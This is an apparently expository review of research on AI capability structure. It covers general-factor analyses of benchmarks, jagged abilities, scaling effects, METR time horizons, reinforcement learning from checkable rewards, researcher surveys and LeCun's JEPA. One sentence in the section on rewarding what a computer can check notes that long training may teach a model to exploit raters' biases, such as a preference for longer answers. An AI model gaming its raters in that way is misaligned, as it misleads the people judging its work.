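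The result depends partly on the choice of tests. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated the general factor. An earlier analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), concluded that the models' abilities did not form a single dimension. The average correlation in that analysis was 0.56, according to a review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

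Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so even different kinds of tests rank models similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component, of borderline significance, and named it after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that scored high on it tended to be strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and, apparently, mathematics.

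### A strong factor without balance

Suppose three successive models score 20, 50 and 90 on one test and 5, 10 and 15 on another. The two sets correlate at 0.997, so the first principal component explains 99.8% of the variance. Yet the gap between the tests grows from 15 points to 40 and then 75. The widening gap doesn't show up in the analysis because converting the scores to z-scores removes each test's average and spread, which are needed to measure balance.

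An ability that every model lacks has no effect on the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on the AGI score's measure of storing new memories. If every model did, these scores wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with scores for other abilities. The general factor could then explain 100% of the variance in the other scores, even though none of the models could store new memories.

Real models show the same combination of a strong factor and uneven abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three psychological tests of specific mental functions. In one, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. The score, from 0 to 1, rewards finding all the tokens without needlessly reopening boxes. In one condition, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it received only pictures and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text.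 Eleven people, working from memory, averaged about 0.96 on the easier picture version and 0.88 on the harder one. Several models scored close to zero on the harder version, even with a full record of their moves.

Across the ten models, those with higher averages on standard benchmarks nevertheless tended to have higher averages on these new tests too (a correlation of 0.86), but they didn't necessarily handle pictures as well as text. Scores on one picture test, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes, barely correlated with the standard benchmarks (0.09), although ten models at most are too few for a precise estimate.

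### Why scores rise together

A general factor also doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that people's scores on different tests correlate because each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. If every test used 60 out of 100 equally important, unrelated abilities, chosen at random, two tests would share 36 of them on average and correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6.

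*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes two further complications with models. Most were trained on much of the same internet text, so their scores may rise together because of the data. Newer models are also better at almost everything, so scores would correlate in a sample that runs from GPT-2 to GPT-5, much as shoe size would correlate with vocabulary in a group of people aged three to thirty. Epoch AI likewise warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks whose results span many years.

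Krakauer's table has 39 models, released from February 2019 to December 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the cells contain a score. Nineteen models have results on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explains 90% of the variance in those results. Release date alone explains 47% to 72% of the variance in each test. When Krakauer subtracts a straight-line trend over time from each test's scores and repeats the analysis, the first component's share falls to 77%. The overall improvement in newer models therefore explains part of that share, but most of it remains.

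Subtracting the trend over time can't remove the effect of money and effort. If two companies release models in the same month, the model from the company with more computing power and staff will probably be better at both arithmetic and programming, even if learning one doesn't help with the other. Companies also optimise their models for the same well-known tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure, since designers choose tasks with current models in mind and developers then build models to do well on them.

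One general method has improved many measured skills at once, which would be surprising if each skill needed its own design. These findings can't show whether the same method will improve the skills that are far behind.

### Has the general factor weakened?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to what happened after models began to specialise. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four tests (the core set without graduate science) in each. His permutation test, which shuffles the scores within each column to see what unrelated tests would produce, gives a standard for comparison:

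| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component | Share that unrelated tests exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | Not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | Not calculated |

Krakauer attributes the peak to all laboratories training larger models in much the same way at the time. Afterwards some concentrated on written reasoning, some on code and some on tools, so a model's score on one test became a weaker predictor of its score on another.

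The last figure is too uncertain to support this. With seven models, unrelated tests would reach 64% by chance one time in twenty, and with four models they would do so more often. A share of 64% is therefore compatible with a general factor that collapsed, weakened or stayed the same. This is why Krakauer calls the result descriptive. No second factor passed his permutation test in any period where he could apply it.

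The earlier drop from 92% to 80% is based on more data, but specialisation isn't the only possible cause. When most models approach full marks, the remaining differences between them are partly luck. The programming test has 164 problems, so a model with a true accuracy of 92% will typically score about two points above or below that. If the models' true accuracies also differ by about two points, half of the variation in their scores is noise, and a true correlation of 0.9 with another ability would appear as roughly 0.6. The general factor can therefore appear to weaken just because the tests have become too easy.

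Krakauer also reports that the effective number of dimensions in the five core tests rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. This measure is 1 when a single component explains all the variation in scores and 5 when five components explain equal shares. But the component sizes he lists for all 19 models give a value of 1.2, so the full set shows no such rise.

His claim that abilities trade off against one another has a similar weakness. After he subtracts the first component, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlate negatively, and the average across all ten is −0.24. Most of this negative correlation results from the subtraction itself. Because the five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a model above zero on one test must be below zero on others. With five tests, this produces an average correlation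 of about −1/4 even if no skill trades off against another. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), though these patterns concern only the tenth of the variance that the first component does not explain.

### Changing only the size

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides size, which makes the effect of scale hard to isolate. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounted for about 29% of the variation in that factor between models. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Comparing different sizes within one family of open models, such as Qwen3-VL, isolates the effect of scale better.

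*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) examined two such families, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31% as the OPT models grew. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Over the same range, the prediction error on those questions fell by 31%, from about 3.1 to 2.1. Marín calls this a ceiling on knowledge retrieval and concludes that going beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters brings little benefit on such tasks in these families.

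He also says that the models learned to be confidently wrong, but his formula for the error doesn't fit that description. It is the average of −ln p, as in the scaling law, so a drop from 3.1 to 2.1 means the probability of the correct answer typically rose from 4.5% to 12%. The models were getting closer to the right answer, but a model that picks the most likely option earns no points until the right answer is more likely than every other option, so it still fails if it gives a wrong one 13%.

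The measurement may also be unreliable. Every OPT model answered between 48 and 51 of the 250 sampled questions correctly. Scores this similar, and lower than guessing would give, could come from a habit such as always choosing the same letter. In another experiment in the same paper, two OPT models scored 44% and 50% on MMLU questions, which is consistent with a sample of only 16 questions.

Even if the measurement is right, the ceiling isn't a limit of the transformer. The models that Ilić and Gignac analysed had a median size of about 7 billion parameters and averaged 43% on MMLU questions about statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. Other models of similar size and design had therefore passed the ceiling, presumably because they were trained better. Marín ran his experiments in January 2024 and leaves open whether the ceiling came from the architecture or from the way these two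 model families were built.

### How an average can hide a stalled skill

Because a rare skill barely affects the average error in the scaling law, that average can keep falling while the skill stalls. If a fraction f of tokens depends on the skill, the average is

L = (1 − f) · L_rest + f · L_skill

Suppose the skill matters for one token in a thousand, and on those tokens the model gives the right token a probability of one in a thousand, which is an error of 6.9. The error on all other tokens is 2.0, so the average error is 2.005. A larger model reduces the error on other tokens to 1.8 but makes no progress on the skill, and the average falls to 1.805. If the larger model had also mastered the skill perfectly, the average would have been only slightly lower, at 1.798.

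The skill may be much more common in use than in the training text. If one request in five depends on it, users will see the model fail a fifth of the time, even though the failure accounts for less than half a percent of the average error. More training examples of the skill would raise f, and with it the pressure to learn the skill, without any change of architecture.

### When larger models do worse

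Some problems seem to be harder for larger models than for smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Larger models did better on 48.1% of the problems, but smaller ones did better on 7.7% (115 problems), by an average of 28 percentage points. Most of the remaining problems didn't distinguish between the two groups.

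Hakim suspected that large models get some problems wrong because they write too much. He gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models again but limited the length of their responses, for example to 50 words for a mathematics problem. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67%, while the small models' accuracy fell by three percentage points.

| Benchmark | Problems where small models did better | Small models' lead, normal answers | Small models' lead, short answers |
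|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU-STEM) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| Reading (BoolQ) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

The ranking reversed on only two of the five benchmarks, which together had 24 of the problems. In school arithmetic, the large models' new lead equals one problem out of 13. Hakim's selection of problems also exaggerates the original gap. If many models attempt 1,485 problems, the small ones will beat the large ones on some by luck, and selecting those problems guarantees the small models a lead that would shrink with different models. Two of the four "large" models had 32 and 67 billion parameters, below Hakim's own threshold of 70 billion.

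The gain from shorter answers is still large, and it counts against an architectural explanation, because the same weights gave better answers after the instructions changed. Hakim thinks the verbosity may come from training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer longer answers and larger models are better at learning what raters like, but he hasn't tested this. Forbidding all reasoning lowered accuracy in both groups compared with short answers, so the large models still needed to write out some reasoning.

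### What small open models can say about the strongest ones

OPT and Pythia learned from roughly 300 billion tokens, while Patel estimates that leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions. Leading models also go through long reinforcement learning, and many use only part of the network for each token. A ceiling in OPT is therefore weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

A small transformer that learns a skill shows that the architecture permits it, but one that fails might still succeed with more parameters, better data or a different reward. Failure is stronger evidence of a lasting limit when it persists across several model sizes and kinds of training, and when scores stay flat well above chance, where a small improvement would be visible.

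Researchers still need the open model families because they often don't know even the size of a leading model. Krakauer found parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models he studied.

### Is the spread between abilities narrowing?

No analysis from 2026 appears to have tracked the spread between abilities over several generations of leading models, using many tests and a human comparison. The best-known summary of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, can't measure this spread because it places every model and every benchmark on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which explains the method, acknowledges that this is a simplification. Two models with the same index could have very different strengths and weaknesses.

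Raw scores suggest that the gap between models' strong and weak areas has narrowed somewhat. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by 34 points a year in competition mathematics, a weak area, and by only 9 in general knowledge, a strong one. But general knowledge scores were already close to the maximum and had little room to rise, so part of the narrowing is a result of how the tests are scored, as with the jaggedness index.

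Whether the gap between two skills shrinks or grows can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 90% on one test and from 90% to 99% on another. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 40 to 9. But the odds of a correct answer on the stronger test go from 9 times those on the weaker test to 11 times, so by that measure the gap grows slightly. Lewis argues that claims about the size of an improvement are unreliable because no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like degrees Celsius. Morris and colleagues compare each score with the spread of human scores, which at least gives different tests a common reference, but most benchmarks lack a proper human sample.

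Haznitrama and colleagues tested whether models and people find the same things hard by comparing the order of difficulty across the versions of their tests. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, agreement between two people was typically 0.79. Agreement with people was 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.72 for GPT-5, and near zero or negative for the other eight models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were also the strongest models in the group, which hints that profiles may become more human as models improve. However, the order of difficulty does not measure the size of the gaps, and GPT-5 still lost more than a third of its score when it had to find the boxes from pictures alone.

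## Uneven performance in use and how training produces it

People using a model at work have to judge for themselves which tasks it can do, unlike benchmark designers, who choose the tasks in advance. The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well people make this judgement. Management consultants given GPT-4 did much better on one realistic assignment and worse on another.

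### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The 758 participants worked for Boston Consulting Group. Each first did a similar assignment without AI to measure their skill. The researchers then assigned them at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in writing prompts.

About half of the participants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch in 18 steps, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. The researchers designed the second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

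| Result | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, compared with no AI | – | +38% | +42.5% |
| Shoe: share of steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brands: correct answers | 84.5% | 70% | 60% |
| Brands: time taken, compared with no AI | – | −18% | −30% |
| Brands: rated quality of the advice, compared with no AI | – | +17.9% | +25.1% |

The prompt training helped slightly on the shoe task. On the brand task, the consultants who received it were wrong more often, though that difference is only borderline significant. Graders preferred advice written with AI even when it recommended the wrong brand, so a chief executive reading it would have had little warning that the advice was wrong.

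The researchers built the second assignment around a weakness of GPT-4, so the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The experiment also measured consultants using GPT-4, not the model alone. In the 2026 journal version, Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the decline to consultants relying too much on the AI. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4's own mistake came from its design or its training.

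### Gaps in taste and judgement

By November 2026, Mollick, one of the researchers behind that experiment, thought the frontier had moved a long way. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. He says the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

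In one test, Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this, but the model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first attempt. In another, he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. The model compared 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped the test before the launch, so it doesn't show whether the model could run the business.

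The gaps were clearest when Mollick asked for a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model's first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course website with tests. Its next was a childish game in which the player rings bells. Its explanation of why a poem's rhythm mattered offered confident interpretations that took no account of what Auden had said about the poem. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed within minutes.

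The model could produce the better version, so its weakness was in judging its own work. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own vague instructions, and a human designer might also have needed several drafts. His account covers only a few projects. It includes no comparison with a person attempting the same ones and no test of whether the model would remember his preferences in a later session.

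### Half the time, or four times in five

A few impressive projects are also weak evidence of reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which rates tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which it should succeed 50% and 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts its 80% horizon at just over three hours. These figures describe the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

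METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a person needs and H is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success and β determines how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. If H is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3 hours, β is about 0.83. The same curve then gives these lengths:

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
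|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

The last rows are only extrapolated. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so the curve is least trustworthy in that range. Still, a model that succeeds half the time on two-day tasks may not be reliable enough to do half-hour tasks unsupervised if mistakes would have serious consequences.

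The gap between the two horizons matters for generality as well as for safety. It exists because a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. If tasks that take people equally long were equally hard for a model, and it always performed the same way, the rate would drop from 100% to zero at a single length and both horizons would be the same. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed results show inconsistency, while the tasks it always passed or always failed show that its abilities were uneven even among tasks of similar length in a few technical fields.

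METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the point where success falls to half requires enough tasks longer than that point, and there are few of them. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double is much more certain, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

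Even a precise horizon would be weak evidence of general ability, because most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the tasks have clear criteria that a computer can check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and it has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons for real work. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Those data might understate progress, though, if employees give better models harder work.

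### Rewarding what a computer can check

The difference between clean and messy tasks could come from training instead of the architecture. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on its code. In a common version of the method, training makes attempt i more or less likely in proportion to

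r_i − r̄

where r_i is the reward for that attempt and r̄ is the average reward. If two out of eight attempts pass, r̄ is 0.25. The successful attempts get +0.75 and the others −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to write code like the successful attempts. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In a review of 2025 that Willison quotes, Karpathy says this kind of training leads models to develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

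No program can check an essay or a business strategy in this way. Developers can use ratings from people or from another model, but these are less accurate. Suppose a model writes 16 answers whose quality follows a normal distribution, and training favours the one with the highest rating. If the ratings are perfect, that answer will be about 1.77 standard deviations better than average. If the ratings correlate at only 0.3 with quality, the advantage shrinks to 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53. The model can still improve, but more slowly. Long training may also teach it to exploit the raters' biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

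Developers also decide which skills to work on. Karpathy's example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. According to a summary of a 2026 interview that he published and MarketNews reposted, this may have been partly because GPT-4's training included far more chess data, and not only because its general intelligence had improved. OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4 trained on some chess data, but outsiders can't compare how much each model trained on, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing".

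The summary condenses this account into a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the factors are multiplied, a skill should stay weak if any one of them is close to zero. But nobody has measured these factors, and with four to choose from, it is easy to explain almost any failure afterwards. Karpathy complains that Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a program of a hundred thousand lines but told him to walk to a car wash. A computer could easily mark that answer, so low verifiability doesn't explain the mistake, but someone using the formula could still attribute it to a lack of attention or economic value.

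The account is easier to test if its predictions are stated before the results are known. One prediction is that a weak skill will improve once developers can score it and train on it, without a change of architecture. The BabyVision experiment gave this mixed support. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance at completing flat patterns but not at tracing lines, although a computer can score both. Another prediction is that models from different companies will have different weaknesses, because the companies train on different things. If most transformers share a weakness, the architecture is a more likely cause, unless all the companies have neglected the same skill.

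The account predicts slower progress in skills that are hard to score, such as choosing a research question, than in code and mathematics. Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how much of what a model learns from checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to score.

### Does training on code improve judgement?

Training on code could teach general habits, such as checking one's work, that also help with tasks no program can mark. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest evaluations, which included such tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered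 none of these evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results fit the prediction that judgement lags behind coding, but they don't measure transfer, because a skill can be weak and still be improving through training in another field. METR also evaluates finished public models, which may differ in much more than their training on code. A better test would train copies of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, then have people grade their research plans without knowing which copy wrote them. If more training led to better plans, developers could strengthen judgement without scoring it directly. Otherwise, more training on code would widen the gap between coding and judgement.

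Claude Fable 5.2's work on the Auden course is weak evidence of some transfer, because literary research is also hard to score automatically. But the model may have learned most of what this work required from the scholarship in its training data.

### Why unevenness may last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner gives four reasons to expect AI abilities to remain uneven. The first is that some tasks are easier to verify than others. Planning a child's summer, for example, isn't intellectually demanding, but it involves dates, reviews and which camps the child's friends are attending, and there is no obvious way to score the result.

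Her second reason is that some jobs depend on knowledge that is hard to put into a context window. A programmer's code is already text, but a colleague who manages grants at Toner's university has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to call when a system doesn't work. Her third reason is that some settings are hostile. An agent that deals with the public or works for an army may face people who are trying to mislead it, while a scientist's AI research assistant does not.

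The last reason is that the divide between thinking and physical work is less clear than it seems. A senior chemist can advise a younger one by video call, so giving advice counts as a remote task. But the advice may draw on decades of building equipment and finding out why it doesn't work.

None of these reasons depends on the transformer. A different architecture might learn an office's unwritten rules more easily, but it would still face hostile users and a shortage of clear rewards. Lasting unevenness would therefore not by itself prove an architectural limit. Toner also accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. Her claim is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

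The opposing view is that unevenness will stop mattering as the weakest abilities improve. If a system's worst skill is better than an expert's, few users will care that its best skill is better still. Balanced general intelligence also doesn't require equal strengths. Toner describes two versions of this view and doesn't rule out either. In one, AI systems will soon be able to replace remote workers entirely. In the other, they will automate AI research and fix their own remaining weaknesses.

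Until the weakest abilities are good enough, though, improving the strongest may achieve little. Suppose a job has ten independent steps, and a model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time each and at the tenth 60% of the time. It completes the job about 55% of the time. Raising the nine strong steps to 99.9% increases this only to 59%, while raising the weak one to 90% increases it to 82%. A person could also do the weak step, which is why Toner thinks teams of people and AI systems may remain useful for a long time.

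### What scale does in Gans's model

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, provides a way to calculate how far scale alone could solve this problem. His landscape of knowledge is a line of tasks, along which the right answer changes randomly, like the path of a drifting particle. Between the points where it knows the answer, the AI makes the best possible estimate. For a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

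σ² = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Users know how good the AI is on average but can't see where the gaps are.

To show why the average is misleading, Gans describes a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ and the gap around a typical task is twice as long. The average error is then 1/(3λ).

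Scaling increases λ. Doubling the number of points halves the average gap and the average error, but the gaps still vary just as much relative to their average. On a bridge with equal numbers of 1-metre and 4-metre spans, the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance people walk. In this sense, scale reduces errors without making the AI less jagged.

However, users usually care about whether an error is too large for their purpose, and by that standard scale helps a lot in this model. If the largest error a user can accept equals the current average error, Gans's assumptions imply that about 38% of tasks exceed it. With three times as many known points, the share falls to about 4%, and with ten times as many, it is below one in 100,000. The long gaps are still long compared with the others, but almost none still matter to that user. This supports the view that unevenness becomes unimportant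 as the weakest abilities improve.

That result depends on new knowledge being spread evenly. Gans notes that if the density of knowledge differs between kinds of task, some areas can stay hard even when total knowledge is large. On Karpathy's account, we should expect this unevenness, because companies add most of their training where answers are checkable and valuable.

The single line also overstates the benefit of scaling, because real tasks differ in many ways at once. Ten times as many points make the average gap on a line ten times shorter, but in a ten-dimensional space they reduce the typical distance between neighbouring points by only about a fifth. The model also treats more parameters, more data, better retrieval and specialised training as increases in λ, so it can't show which of them would fill a particular gap.

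## What researchers believe and what they are building instead

AI developers must choose between more scale, different training and a new design long before anyone can prove which will fill the remaining gaps. Most researchers who answered surveys in early 2025 doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI. A few prominent researchers have left large AI companies to build something else, while OpenAI and Anthropic have kept improving their language models.

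### What the surveys asked

The most quoted figure is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, as reported in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. It comes from a survey of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's community for AAAI (2025), the association's report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers ran the survey and worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

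The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI systems with bodies. The 76% is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, although Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents it as a share of all 475. If half of the respondents answered those questions, 76% would be about 180 people.

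Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the question as being about large language models, but the question's wording, "current AI approaches", is broader. The phrase also leaves open whether reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools count as part of what developers would scale up. "Unlikely" is weaker than "impossible", so someone who gave scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI would be among the 76% even if they didn't believe in an architectural limit.

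Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% (about a third of all respondents) thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts. It is unclear what "50%" means here, since it could refer to a system's code, its computing time or its steps of reasoning.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also from early 2025, surveyed AI experts on a broader statement, "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI". Only 27% agreed, even though the statement doesn't require scaling to be enough. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, while academics and engineers averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. Safety researchers may have followed the leading models more closely, or people who already expected AGI may have been more likely to go into safety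 research.

Both surveys predate the 2026 models. In spring 2025, models failed almost every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a test they have since nearly mastered. Henry Kautz, who chaired one of the AAAI report's chapters, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers' perception lags a year or two behind the technology. If so, some respondents were judging the systems of 2023. The AAAI panel listed planning and continual learning among the weaknesses of AI systems. Models have since become much better at long tasks that require planning, but they still don't learn continuously. No later survey appears to have repeated either question, so it is unclear how many respondents would give the same answer today.

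### The sceptics

Yann LeCun told the news agency AFP that larger language models would not be enough for human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and has since left to found AMI Labs. He objects mainly to what language models learn to predict, and his alternative predicts something more abstract than words or pixels.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law did for computer chips, and that predicting words well is different from understanding. He noted that Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle. He also expected longer reasoning to help mostly in mathematics and code, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, and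 thought it was unlikely to cope with the open-ended real world.

The part of Marcus's argument about mathematics and code has held up well, and METR's finding that models still do badly on tasks requiring judgement gives the rest some support. But he also described the industry as making "mild improvements", which is hard to reconcile with reasoning models later mastering unfamiliar puzzles and games that their critics had designed to be hard for them. His case is strongest against the narrow claim that scaling alone is enough, because much of that progress came from reinforcement learning and better harnesses.

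Marcus would replace the single large model with a combination of specialised parts. According to R&D World, he said in a talk that the mind has parts that work in different ways, whereas language models use attention and sequence prediction for everything. This is a reasonable description of people, but it doesn't follow that engineers must build the parts in by hand, because training can also produce specialised parts inside a network that started out uniform.

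Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, has publicly praised Marcus for making the case for "the limitations of LLMs". This fits Sutton's essay, because a model that learns from human writing depends on human knowledge, although R&D World calls the praise a reversal. Both men think language models are not enough, but Sutton wants machines to learn from their own experience, with as little built in as possible, while Marcus wants more built-in structure. A success for either approach would therefore count against the other.

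### Those who expect current methods to get there

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in a 2026 interview that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. He expected it within a couple of years in a form that is "still going to be jagged", but good enough at almost any intellectual task on a computer. He is therefore predicting a higher minimum level of ability across these tasks, with uneven performance above it. That would come close to balanced general intelligence, though without physical skills, if the tasks included work that lasts for months, which requires a system to retain what it learns.

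Brockman also defends something broader than scaling alone. He attributed a new model, code-named Spud, to about two years of research, and said that better pretraining makes the later stages faster because the model makes fewer mistakes as it tries things out. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, only 8% of eight-attempt batches contain at least one success, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward in the others. If it solves the problem in 10% of attempts, 57% of batches contain a success. Scale can therefore help a model learn skills that it would not pick up from text alone.

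Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that what he called "powerful AI" "could come as early as 2026", but could also take much longer. He expected such a system to resemble today's language models but allowed for a different architecture or different training. The 2026 date is often quoted as his forecast for AGI.

Others want both scale and new ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose work helped establish scaling, calls the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. He now thinks it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer). Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, since it would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. Marcus counts Hassabis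 among those who have given up on pure scaling, which makes Hassabis's position sound more negative than it is.

### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which is designed to avoid the problems of predicting video pixel by pixel. Suppose a video shows a ball that is equally likely to roll left or right past a tree. If a model is trained to predict the next frame by minimising the squared error of each pixel, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a faint ball on both sides. The model also has to predict the position of every leaf, which is nearly impossible and rarely matters.

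A JEPA predicts a summary of the missing part. One encoder turns the visible part x into a vector s_x, and another turns the hidden part y into a vector s_y. A predictor P then tries to work out the second from the first:

error = ‖P(s_x, z) − s_y‖²

Here z gives extra information, such as which part is missing or what action a robot took. Because the target is a summary, the encoders can leave out the leaves and keep the ball. They could also turn every input into the same vector, which would reduce the error to zero but make the summaries useless. One way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a slowly changing copy of the first, rather than adjusting it directly to reduce the prediction error.

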